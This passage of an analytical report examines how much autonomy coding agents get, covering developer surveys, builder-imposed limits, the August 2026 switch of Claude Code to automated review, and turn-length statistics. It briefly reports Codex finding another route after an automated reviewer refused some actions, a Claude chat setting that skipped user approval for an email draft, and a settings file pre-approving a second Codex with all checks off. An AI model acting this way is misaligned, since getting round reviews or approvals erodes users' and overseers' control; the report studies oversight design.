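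The accepted level varied with the kind of work, roughly as expected if autonomy is settling at a stable level. The median was level 3 for development, testing and infrastructure, but level 2 for design and planning and for a group of activities including mentoring, learning and communication. One developer wrote of design and planning that "misalignment here can derail entire projects".

Some of the reasons developers gave for limiting autonomy have little to do with how good the models are. Developers accepted less autonomy on tasks they identified with, and one wanted to keep writing code because they enjoyed it. A more capable model doesn't weaken that reason. Developers were also less willing to let AI produce the work, rather than only suggest it, when they felt highly accountable for a task, and they will still be accountable after the next model release. But both effects were small.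 Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, and most developers gain experience every month. A survey at one date can't show whether experience changed their minds or whether people who were already keen on AI started using it earlier.

Level 3 also allows long stretches of unsupervised work. A developer could let an agent work through the night in bypass mode, read the pull request in the morning, and still be at level 3 with respect to the code, because none of it enters the shared project without approval. The agent's run time and its freedom to run commands could both grow for years without changing the median answer. The Microsoft developers mostly want to keep the final say over the result, which is only one part of what permission prompts protect.

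### The autonomy that developers grant

Wu and colleagues asked users of coding agents what they actually do, which may differ from what they would accept. They recruited participants in August and September 2026, some through LinkedIn and referrals and others through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded most of the others because they were completed too quickly. In the LinkedIn and referral group, 251 people finished in under 13 minutes, while the median in the pilot was 24. Of the remaining respondents, nearly two thirds lived in the United States, half used agents daily, and 79% used Claude Code. The researchers call the survey exploratory and do not claim it represents all developers.

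Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. The share who chose 4 or 5 was 53% for testing and 51% for documentation, and was lowest for security and compliance (39%) and planning (34%). This is the order the settling view predicts, since running tests is mostly execution and planning is mostly direction.

The differences between activities are small, however, compared with the differences between people. Even for testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision, and even for planning, 13% let it work independently. Wu and colleagues separated these sources of variation with a model of the form

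rating = overall average + developer's own level + activity's level + remainder

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance, and differences between activities accounted for 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and patterns specific to individual developers, such as trusting agents with planning but never with security.

The Microsoft data support the same conclusion. In Choudhuri and colleagues' model, the kind of work, developers' feelings about each task and their measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding a separate baseline for each developer raised this to 49%.

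So developers on average distinguish between execution and direction, but many individual developers don't draw the line there, which complicates the case that autonomy is settling. If each person keeps to a habitual level, autonomy could still be stable, but the average would depend on who uses agents and would shift whenever a different sort of developer joined. The products may also hide a line that developers would like to draw. Wu and colleagues point out that many agents apply permissions to a whole session or project, so a user who loosens them for testing has often loosened them for everything else.

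Respondents agreed more about when an agent should stop and consult them. Of those surveyed, 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Both preferences are consistent with wanting to keep control of the direction of the work and of anything they can't easily undo.

These preferences seem to follow experience with failures. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to pause over ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. If developers want these pauses because agents have failed, they may stop asking for them once agents fail less often.

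Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy, and coded 175 answers. Two thirds mentioned reliability, such as getting the work right and remembering how a project fits together. In 59%, developers asked for agents whose actions they could observe, limit or undo. Companies are working on all of these, so the present level of autonomy looks more provisional than settled. The second group of answers still gives some support to the view that autonomy is settling, because developers who want to see and reverse what an agent does still want to direct it, even if they approve fewer actions.

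### Limits that builders set

In many companies, the people who build an agent decide how much it can do on its own, and its users never see a permission menu. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Measuring Agents in Production*, using interviews with 20 teams and a survey covering 86 agents in production or pilot use, in fields including banking, healthcare and corporate services. Of the 60 agents for which they had an answer, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Sampling error alone gives the 68% figure a range of about 56% to 80%.

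The interviews show why the numbers are so low. In 16 of the 20 cases, the builders had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works on its own within each stage but can't rearrange the stages or choose a different goal. In another case, an agent recommends how to repair a computer system and an engineer carries out the repair. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with automated checks.

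The limit of 10 steps and the average of 10 actions per prompt in Claude Code are not evidence that agents everywhere work in bursts of about ten. The first is a maximum and the second is an average with a long tail, and a "step" in a company's workflow may contain more or less work than a single Claude Code action.

Pan and colleagues come closest to saying that autonomy is settling, suggesting that human involvement may "endure as a deliberate design principle" rather than fade as a temporary fix. But they also report that builders limited their agents mainly because they couldn't yet rely on them, and reliability is what is most likely to improve. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Leading models' time horizons have grown a great deal since then. The version of the paper in the proceedings of a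 2026 machine-learning conference still uses the 2025 data, and in it the researchers warn against treating their percentages as fixed. A second survey of the same teams would be far more informative about whether they limited their agents on principle.

A more recent example shows builders still limiting autonomy after a year of better models. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where scientists use agents to write and run large computations on shared clusters. It distinguishes three levels of autonomy: at "assist" the agent only proposes changes, at "approve" it acts but needs consent for riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. In November 2026 the default was "approve", and the team had moved no class of action to autopilot. An agent must ask before it submits any computation to the cluster, even if the user has switched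 off confirmation for routine commands.

One case on the platform closely resembles the division of labour we would expect if autonomy is settling at a stable level. A scientist was reconstructing images of the black hole in the galaxy M87, and the first two runs failed. The agent read the error records and found that some of the packaged software was missing. After the scientist approved, it rebuilt the packages and resubmitted the job. The third run completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure, and by then the scientist had typed two messages.

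"No autopilot" is a slightly misleading description of these rules, because agents on the platform can already read files and edit the user's own project folders without asking. Thareja and colleagues also don't present the remaining approvals as permanent. They write that "autonomy must follow evidence", and they name resubmission after a repair as something an agent might one day do unattended. To gather that evidence, the platform records each failure and, after a repaired job finishes, shows the user a card for reporting whether the agent's suggestion worked. The team had no responses to analyse when it published. Since the platform's users were mainly its developers and their collaborators, its rules show how one careful group manages shared equipment and are weak evidence of what scientists in general would choose.

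### Why one measurement can't show stability

The main objection to the settling view is that nearly all of this evidence comes from a single period. Researchers can't tell from one measurement whether autonomy has settled or is still rising.

Anthropic's decision shares are averages over seven months in which tasks were becoming more valuable, so they can't show whether the shares were stable. If users' share of planning decisions had fallen steadily from 75% to 65%, with similar numbers of sessions each month, the average would still have been 70%. No one, including Anthropic, appears to have published decision shares for two separate dates. Anthropic expects to revise its account as "the division of labor" between users and models changes, and Choudhuri and colleagues write that the next model release may shift that division again.

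The existing repeated measurements track agent use and turn length, not how many decisions users hand over to agents. SecurityBrief UK's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports on the Stack Overflow survey, in which agent use nearly doubled while most organisations still limited what agents could do. The survey's comparison over time covers only the number of users, so it doesn't show whether autonomy held steady as adoption grew. The median Claude Code turn has stayed roughly the same length over time, but turn length doesn't show whether the user or the agent made the decisions.

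Decision shares or actions per prompt could stay flat on average even as individual users delegate more, because the number of users is growing so fast. Suppose a tool has 50 novices whose prompts each set off five actions and 50 experts whose prompts each set off 12, and everyone sends the same number of prompts. The average is 8.5 actions per prompt. A year later, all the novices have become experts and 100 new novices have joined. The average is still 8.5, although half of the original users now delegate more than twice as many actions with each prompt.

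A convincing test would follow the same people through several model releases and compare the share of decisions they make themselves, first on tasks of similar size and then on larger ones. The companies that sell the agents already hold most of the data for this. If users still made about 70% of the planning decisions after two or three new models, the view that autonomy is settling would have much better support than it has now. If their share fell, autonomy would be growing in the respect most central to that view, even if the typical turn had not got longer.

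## The case that companies' default settings drive the trend

How much an agent does on its own depends on the model, the user and the product. The model may stop to ask a question or carry on, the user chooses the task and the settings, and the company decides which settings exist and which is the default. People who emphasize the product point out that it changed most in 2026. If a company makes automated review the default instead of permission prompts, auto-approval will rise even if no user has come to trust agents more.

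Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, described from a user's side the difference between choosing automated review and getting it by default. In June he wrote about moving all his work to it, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. Since August, new sessions have started that way for everyone on the same plans, including, as Vonk points out, "everyone who never thought about it".

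### From an option to the default

In March, a team could use automated review in Claude Code only if an administrator approved it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). A developer then had to start the program with a special option and select the mode. OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in late April, also as an option, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explained in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended its version to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, according to its *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026).

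The default changed in August, with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Product | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code | Automated review offered on the Team plan |
| Late April | Codex | Automated review offered |
| Early June | Claude Code | Automated review offered on three cloud platforms |
| 14 August | Claude Code | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
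| 21 October | Claude Science, an app for researchers | On by default wherever available |
| 22 October | Most Claude apps | Default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, announced for the following week |
| By early November | Claude Code | Default on every plan and cloud platform |

Anthropic made automated review the default later than planned for Enterprise plans, customers who pay by usage, and the cloud platforms. In August it expected to make the change within a month, but in the 23 September version of its *Choose a permission mode*, all of them still started with permission prompts. By late November Anthropic said that automated review was the starting mode for all of them from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. That version must have come out before 4 November, because on that day Anthropic removed a fix it had made in the later version 2.1.288.

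It's less clear whether Enterprise customers have the new default in the other Claude apps. Anthropic promised to email their administrators first. Anthropic's *Release notes* up to 12 November have no entry about an Enterprise rollout, but they have none about the October rollout to the other plans either, so the missing entry is weak evidence that Enterprise customers don't have the new default.

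Anthropic still starts some Claude Code sessions with prompts instead of automated review. These include scripted runs and sessions in organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law. Nobody is present to answer prompts in a scripted run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged approval in advance. Some scripted runs could start in automated review before version 2.1.302, so Anthropic has reduced what the agent may do in those runs.

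OpenAI does not appear to have made the same change. Trębacz and colleagues called Auto-review "a safer default" in April, but it was still off by default when two researchers at the University of Washington tested Codex about a month later. OpenAI also had less reason to hurry, since the Codex sandbox already lets most actions run without a prompt.

### What changes for the user

When automated review is on, the user mostly sees the work. Claude may ask the user for approval after a block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

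Users can also set an "ask" rule, which forces a prompt for matching actions in any mode. Anthropic suggests such rules for pushes and pull requests. The programmer who wanted a failing test fixed and a pull request opened would then get two prompts instead of nine.

Users can return from automated review to manual approval for the current session by pressing Shift+Tab once in a terminal, or for all later sessions with a line in a settings file. Asking Claude in the chat to change the mode doesn't work. People who had already saved a different default keep it, although Anthropic asks many of them once whether they want to switch. Everyone else gets a notice. In a terminal, it appears once, at the top of the first session in the new mode.

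It is easier to drift into automated review than out of it. When Claude Code prompts the user to approve a shell command under manual approval, one option is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and removes most later prompts. A session in automated review has few prompts that could offer a switch back to manual approval.

### What else was on the menu

Users can only choose among the settings a product has, so a popular setting may just be the least bad one available. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set permissions, gave the agents tasks and watched which permissions took effect.

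| Agent | Who approved actions | What the user could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | The user, for every action that needed permission | Approve anything in advance |
| ChatGPT agent, in its remote browser | Nobody | Set any permissions |
| Claude, ordinary chat | The user, but sometimes a model without notice | Turn off the model's approvals while keeping the tool |
| Claude Cowork, for office tasks | The user | Take back access to a folder within a session |
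| Codex | The user, or a model if the user turned on Auto-review | Use Auto-review for some tools but not others |

The clearest example of a setting that didn't do what its label suggested was in the Claude chatbot. The researchers chose "Needs approval", yet Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log marked the action as not requiring approval. A user who picked that setting would reasonably believe they were approving every action.

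Michael and Roesner concluded that commercial agents push users to one of two extremes, either constant prompts or a reviewing model they have little control over. The two of them walked through the products without access to the code, and the products have changed since. They also reviewed 21 designs for permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and found more variety than in the commercial products. Twelve designs reduced the work of specifying permissions, and five of those also enforced the permissions by fixed rules or by asking the user, without relying on a model's judgement. So some middle ground is technically possible. Many people who accept automated review may simply prefer it to constant prompts, and may not have seen an option they would like better.

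### When an administrator decides

At work, an administrator may choose the agent's mode instead of the person using it. The administrator can set a starting mode for the whole organisation and still let people switch, or can remove automated review, bypass mode or both so that nobody can select them. Anthropic says that users cannot override either ban when an administrator sets it centrally. If a ban on automated review takes effect while someone is working in that mode, their session leaves it.

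Anthropic has kept adding controls. A setting from 30 October stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the session's working folders, whatever the permission mode. Another, from 6 November, makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise need a permission prompt, then continue with the rest of its work. With this setting, the agent stops less often but is allowed to do less.

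If a Team administrator does nothing, the team now defaults to automated review, whereas in March it defaulted to prompts. An administrator who does act can have just as large an effect. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees. In Anthropic's usage data, that would look like 550 people adopting it, although the company made the decision centrally.

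### Fewer stops and more pull requests

Writing for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. She doesn't define an interruption, but she attributes the change to sessions pausing less often, so permission prompts must count as interruptions.

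That makes part of the effect automatic. Suppose eight evenly spaced prompts divide 45 minutes of an agent's work into nine five-minute stretches. Without the prompts, the agent works nine times as long between interruptions, but the task and the total working time are the same. The figure is good evidence that prompts disappeared, but it doesn't show that people handed over bigger jobs. Vorwerck also published it a week before the default changed, when most people in automated review had chosen it or had an administrator who did. Those people may have had longer tasks to begin with.

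OpenAI's figure is larger and counts something else. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have stopped the agent for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The ratio is

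720 / 3 = 240

which fits "roughly 200", though with so few stops one more or one fewer would change it to 180 or 360. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the kind of work and on how the sandbox is set up.

Codex still stops when it finishes or has a question, so a 200-fold drop in approval stops doesn't mean that it runs 200 times longer on its own. In the 45-minute example, approval stops fall from eight to none, but Codex can run on its own for at most 45 minutes.

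Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted automated review, people who use the feature ship about 25% more pull requests than people who don't. Programmers who turn on new features early may have been more productive already, and work that an agent can do unattended may divide naturally into many small pull requests. The count also doesn't measure how large the changes were or whether colleagues accepted them.

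The staggered change of default offers a better test. For several weeks after 14 August, Team customers started in automated review while Enterprise customers still started with prompts. Suppose Team users went from 10 pull requests a week to 11.5 over that period, and Enterprise users from 12 to 12.5. The estimated effect of the new default would be

(11.5 − 10) − (12.5 − 12) = 1

or one extra pull request a week, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. This avoids comparing enthusiasts with everyone else, because it includes the Team users who never touched the setting. Anthropic has the data to do this but doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

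### Why people keep the setting they get

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from retirement savings. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Employees hired earlier had to sign up. Among workers hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

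Defaults could have less influence in Claude Code than in retirement plans, because people rarely think about their retirement plan, while a programmer can see the permission mode on the screen and change it with a keystroke. But more people could keep the new default of automated review than kept the old default of prompts. Someone who starts with prompts is reminded of the setting many times a day, often while trying to get something done, while someone who starts in automated review may have no reason to think about it until something goes wrong.

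In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested what people choose when they have to set an agent's permissions themselves. The 113 participants had no professional software background. One group had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%).

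The participants were supervising an assistant through a simulated day of only 18 actions, so answering prompts took little effort. A programmer who faces hundreds of prompts might well choose differently. Participants also approved many actions that nobody had requested, so wanting to be asked didn't make them strict. Still, most of them chose to be prompted when no company had made the choice for them, so the number of people using automated review doesn't show how many would have picked it themselves.

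### A break in the usage data

Before August, most Claude Code users in automated review had selected it themselves or had an administrator who did. Since then, the number of users in automated review has also included everyone who kept the default setting.

Suppose 30% of users want automated review enough to turn it on, 10% want prompts enough to turn those back on, and 60% keep whatever they get. With prompts as the default, 30% of users are in automated review. With automated review as the default, 90% are, and nobody has changed their mind. More generally, if *a* is the share who would choose automated review, *m* the share who would choose manual approval and *k* the share who keep the default, then

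share in automated review before = *a*

share in automated review after = 1 − *m* = *a* + *k*

The jump between the two is *k*, which measures how many people keep the default, not how many trust the agent. The share who switch back, *m*, would be much more informative because those people have made a choice. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published *m*.

Counting all manual-approval sessions would overstate the number of people who object to automated review, because some sessions run on manual approval although nobody switched back to it. Claude Code starts that way with certain older models, and sometimes in the first session after installation. It also returns to manual approval after repeated blocks.

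Counting only people who change their default permanently would miss those who switch for particular jobs. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he uses automated review for all his coding. But when Claude reviews colleagues' pull requests for him, he switches back and checks each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which makes business software, checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Both are customers Anthropic chose to feature, so their examples can't show how common this is.

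The same problem affects surveys. Most of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey used Claude Code, and some had probably been moved to automated review only weeks before they rated their agents' autonomy. Their ratings may reflect the new default as much as their own choices.

### Users who had already removed the prompts

A good reply to this argument is that Anthropic was following its users. Around a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode before the change. At Nuro, Zhou had begun building his own automated review system before Anthropic offered one. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person over the company's chat system. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own.

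The new default gives some of these people more supervision, because moving from bypass mode to automated review adds a check on each action. In automated review, Claude Code also ignores allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code, such as one approving every command that starts with "python". The August change therefore gave more autonomy to agents whose users had been answering prompts, and could reduce it for agents whose users had switched the prompts off.

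The case that default settings drive the trend is strong for the rise in auto-approval since August but weak for the earlier growth in the size of tasks. Codex users' requests grew longer between December and May, and tasks in Claude Code became more valuable between October and April. Both changes happened before August, and mostly before either company offered automated review.

New product options may still have contributed before then, even if defaults did not. By the end of April, most of the text that the Codex desktop app processed inside OpenAI came from sessions in Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The hours that agents worked for OpenAI's heaviest internal users nearly doubled between early April and June, possibly in part because the agents waited less often for approval.

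### What the companies gain

OpenAI and Anthropic both defend automated review on safety grounds. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval prompts lead people to switch off the sandbox, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. They found one settings file in OpenAI's own traffic that pre-approved launching a second copy of Codex with all its checks off. Anthropic makes a similar argument and cites an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

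Anthropic's advice has loosened as well. In March, it recommended using automated review in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. By September, it listed no isolation requirement and described a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The people who set the default are also unusually heavy users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that he and his team had used automated review exclusively for many months and couldn't imagine going back, according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. The new default extends their way of working to users who almost all know the product's weaknesses less well than they do.

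Companies also have a financial incentive to encourage longer unattended runs. Anthropic says that automated review makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. Customers billed by usage pay more when the model runs longer. The incentive is weaker for subscribers on a fixed monthly price, because their extra use takes up Anthropic's computing power at no extra charge until they reach a limit or move to a more expensive plan. In August, Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the reviewing model, which removed one reason to keep the permission prompts.

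Companies also have reasons to be cautious. When an agent deletes something important in a mode the user chose, the user bears much of the blame, as Vonk accepted in June. If the company made that mode the default, the company bears more of the blame. Large customers have the most to lose from such an accident and the most power to complain, and Anthropic gave their administrators extra time to review the change in default.

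## Do typical sessions or the longest ones show the trend?

Well before the default settings changed in August 2026, people disagreed about whether agents were working alone for longer. Much of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, which found that the typical Claude Code turn had stayed at about 45 seconds while the longest turns had nearly doubled in length. People can correctly cite the same logs as evidence that autonomy is settling, based on the typical turn, or that mandates keep widening, based on the longest ones.

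### What Anthropic measured

The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions and see when Claude started, when it stopped and whether the user interrupted it. For agents that other companies build on Claude, they took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls from the API, the interface through which outside software calls the model.

The Claude Code data show how long turns last, but only in one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The tool calls come from thousands of customers in many industries, but a single call doesn't show how long the agent had been running or what it did next. Anthropic can't see whether a person later reviews the agent's work in the customer's own software, and it can't reliably tell real work from tests. Claude classified the calls, and privacy limits kept the researchers from checking its classifications against the underlying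 data, although they validated some of them on internal data.

The two samples also weight long runs differently. In a list of turns, a 45-minute turn with 300 tool calls counts once, the same as a ten-second turn with one call. In a random sample of tool calls, the long turn is 300 times as likely to appear. The API data therefore show where most agent activity happens, while the Claude Code turn lengths show how long the agent works after a typical instruction. Only the turn lengths are tracked over time.

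In that series, the median varied between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes in February, according to Anthropic. A user with average habits who sends Claude 50 messages every working day would see a turn that long about once a month.

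Anthropic considers the longest turns more revealing than typical ones because they come from the most ambitious uses and so show where autonomy is heading. That is reasonable if ordinary users later work the way the heaviest users do now. But the longest one in a thousand turns could also come from a small group whose habits never spread, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people produced them.

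### Later figures from other sources

Anthropic does not appear to have extended the series past February. Its June study of Claude Code sessions counted actions per prompt instead. Three outside datasets cover later months.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from public software projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs their work with agents. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from the daily work of 43 developers in their own research group. Jellyfish Research, part of a company that tracks the productivity of programming teams, used Claude Code records from the company's customers.

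| Data | Period | Median turn | Longer turns | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interactive Claude Code use | October 2025 to February 2026 | about 45 seconds | stable at nearly every percentile below the 99th | under 25 minutes, then over 45, then about 42 |
| Claude Code in public projects | January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 90th percentile under 1.5 minutes | 55 minutes |
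| Claude Code and Codex, 43 developers | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 90th percentile 6.4 minutes, 99th 44 minutes | not published |
| Claude Code at Jellyfish's customers | spring 2026 | 1 minute | 95th percentile 8 minutes, 99th 27 minutes | 94 minutes |

The typical turn lasts a minute or less in all four sources. Jellyfish's median is the least informative because its formula adds one minute to the measured span, so no turn can come out shorter than a minute. Its high 99.9th percentile may also have a technical cause, since Jellyfish Research did not separate interactive sessions from scripted runs, which can go on for hours. Anthropic counted only interactive sessions.

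None of the outside data show the longest turns continuing to grow. Baumann and colleagues write that agents "work autonomously for longer", but in their data the median is stable and the longest turns fluctuate. Some fluctuation is unavoidable because the sample contains so few very long turns. If about 69% of the 229,000 prompts went to Claude Code, as 69% of the sessions did, only about 160 turns lie above the 99.9th percentile. That is four or five a week over eight months, so a few unusual jobs could shift that percentile substantially. The mix of projects also changed as the sample grew from 205 projects in the April release to 707 in September, and about 16% of all sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

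Jellyfish Research tracked the 99.9th percentile of run length separately for two Claude models. Opus 4.6 held steady at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. Opus 4.7 started lower in mid-March, spiked above 150 minutes while people were first trying it, and settled near 90 by late April, within the older model's range. Jellyfish concluded that newer models were lengthening the longest runs, but the data fits a burst of experiments better than a lasting increase.

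The published turn lengths therefore show one clear rise, in the last months of 2025, and no clear direction since. Jellyfish's series is short and the sample from public projects is too small to detect a modest change, so we can't conclude that growth has stopped.

### When the users change

Anthropic suggests that the typical turn stayed short partly because so many new people were joining. New users can hide a change among existing ones, as they can with actions per prompt.

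Suppose 2% of new users' turns are long, compared with 4% of experienced users' turns. The two groups are equally large and everyone takes the same number of turns, so the overall share is 3%. Then the product grows until new users make up three quarters of the total, and in both groups the share of long turns rises by half a percentage point. The overall share is now

0.75 × 2.5% + 0.25 × 4.5% = 3%

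Growth in the number of new users took away exactly as much as the change in behaviour added.

The same effect can also raise the overall share of long turns. If half of the new users in this example then stopped using the product, the share would rise to 3.3%, even though nobody who stayed had changed their habits.

A changing user base could easily have caused the decline after mid-January, because the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers took as many turns as the earlier users but no very long ones, the length exceeded by one turn in a thousand among all users would be the length exceeded by two in a thousand among the earlier users. In Jellyfish's data, one turn in a hundred exceeded 27 minutes and one in a thousand exceeded 94. On a smooth curve between those points, doubling the share of turns shortens the length they exceed by about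 31%. As a rough estimate, that would reduce 45 minutes to 31.

The actual fall was only to about 42 minutes. Newcomers surely produced some long turns, so 31 minutes overstates their effect. Still, the earlier users' longest turns may well have kept growing while the overall figure fell. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

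The Latent Space newsletter's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* also links the dip in the same chart to the doubling of the user base, and adds that turn lengths rebounded with the release of Opus 4.6. If the new model caused the rebound, capability matters more than Anthropic's account implies. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the chart covers at most two and a half weeks of its use.

Turn lengths broken down by users' experience would remove most of this uncertainty. Anthropic published approvals and interruptions by the number of sessions a user had completed, but doesn't appear to have published turn lengths that way.

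### Where the agent's time goes

The median gives every request equal weight, so it is a poor guide to how much work agents do alone. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the median request took 38 seconds, but the average was 4.3 minutes. The shorter half of requests therefore made up less than 8% of the agents' working time. The longest 1% lasted at least 44 minutes each and made up at least 10%.

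The same figures imply that the longest tenth of requests took at least a third of the agents' total working time. If those requests doubled in length, that total would grow by a third or more, but the median wouldn't change. So unsupervised work can increase a lot while the median stays stable. The exact shares come from one group of computer scientists, whose experiments can run for hours, and other users probably have fewer long requests.

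An average has the opposite weakness, because a few very long turns can raise it sharply. Baumann and colleagues report an average of 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it, even though nine in ten Claude Code turns in their data took under a minute and a half. The averages may include other agents, but a few extremely long turns could also explain the gap. If one turn in a thousand lasted 60 hours, perhaps because someone left a session waiting over a weekend, those turns would add 3.6 minutes to the average.

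A more useful measure would be the share of an agent's working time spent in turns longer than some fixed length, such as half an hour. It would capture the long turns that percentiles below the 99th miss, and it would depend less on the few longest ones. No company appears to publish it.

### What shortens and lengthens a turn

Agents can get more autonomy while their turns get shorter. In February, Anthropic released a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the model's writing and reasoning took about 40% of the time per request and tools about 60%. At that split, fast mode would cut a 45-minute turn to about 34 minutes, with no change in the task or in the user's supervision.

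Subagents can shorten a turn even more. Four 15-minute tasks take an hour if one agent does them in sequence, but four subagents working at once can finish them in little more than 15 minutes. The user has delegated the same amount of work, and may find it harder to follow when it runs in parallel. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions.

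Slow tools have the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the 4% of tool calls that took more than a minute accounted for 85% of all tool time. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for automated tests and deployment steps to finish, and another that was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output. Both runs appear in the data as very long autonomous turns, although the agents were deciding almost nothing for most of that time.

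Some of the waiting is for the user. Anthropic ends a turn when Claude asks a question, but SyFI, which published the logs of the 43 developers, counts from the user's message to the agent's final response, including any wait for a tool. Claude Code asks questions through a tool, so the minutes a user spends thinking about an answer can count as the agent's time. Permission prompts may have the same effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the tool was not running for 18.6% of the time Codex spent on tool calls, and they suspect that the longest of these delays were waits for approval. Switching the prompts off gives the agent more freedom and may shorten its turns, even as the stretches between interruptions get longer.

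It isn't always clear from a log where a turn begins, because a harness sends the model reminders and scheduled messages in the same format as messages from the user. *TraceDance* (2026), a system for building tests from recorded agent sessions, separates the user's messages from the automated ones. Users wrote 74.8% of the messages in this format in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, an agent that also wakes itself up on a schedule. An average OpenClaw session had 22.2 tool calls. Analysts could report that as about two calls per turn if they count every such message as the start of a turn, or almost seven if they count only the user's own messages.

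### Deployment overhang

Anthropic uses "deployment overhang" for the claim that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI make a similar argument. If they are right, users could have agents work alone for much longer, without any new model, by giving them bigger jobs or checking on them less.

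Anthropic's main evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly through several model releases. If capability set the limit, turn lengths should jump when a better model comes out and stay flat in between. Growth between releases suggests that users let the same model run longer over time, and it could presumably have run that long earlier. But people switch to new models over days or weeks, and the chart shows a seven-day average, so a jump would look gradual. Anthropic also improved the Claude Code software throughout the period.

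Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, by Claude's own classification, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during those months. Better models would produce both changes even if users had always given Claude as much freedom as it could handle, so the result doesn't show that they had been giving it less.

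Anthropic compares the 42-minute turn with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours, but the size of the gap, and whether there is one, depends on the agent's speed and the success rate a user requires. An agent that works about seven times as fast as a skilled person would finish a task that takes the person five hours in one 42-minute turn. A user who wants the agent to succeed four times in five should expect a shorter horizon, an hour and a quarter on the simplified curve given earlier. An agent about 1.8 times as fast as a person could finish a task of that length in 42 minutes.

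Baumann and colleagues make the same comparison with later figures, a 55-minute turn and a 12-hour horizon. The agent would now have to work about 13 times as fast as a person to finish a 12-hour task in one such turn, which suggests that capability has grown faster than turn length. However, the two pairs of figures come from different groups of users, and a stricter success rate would change the required speed.

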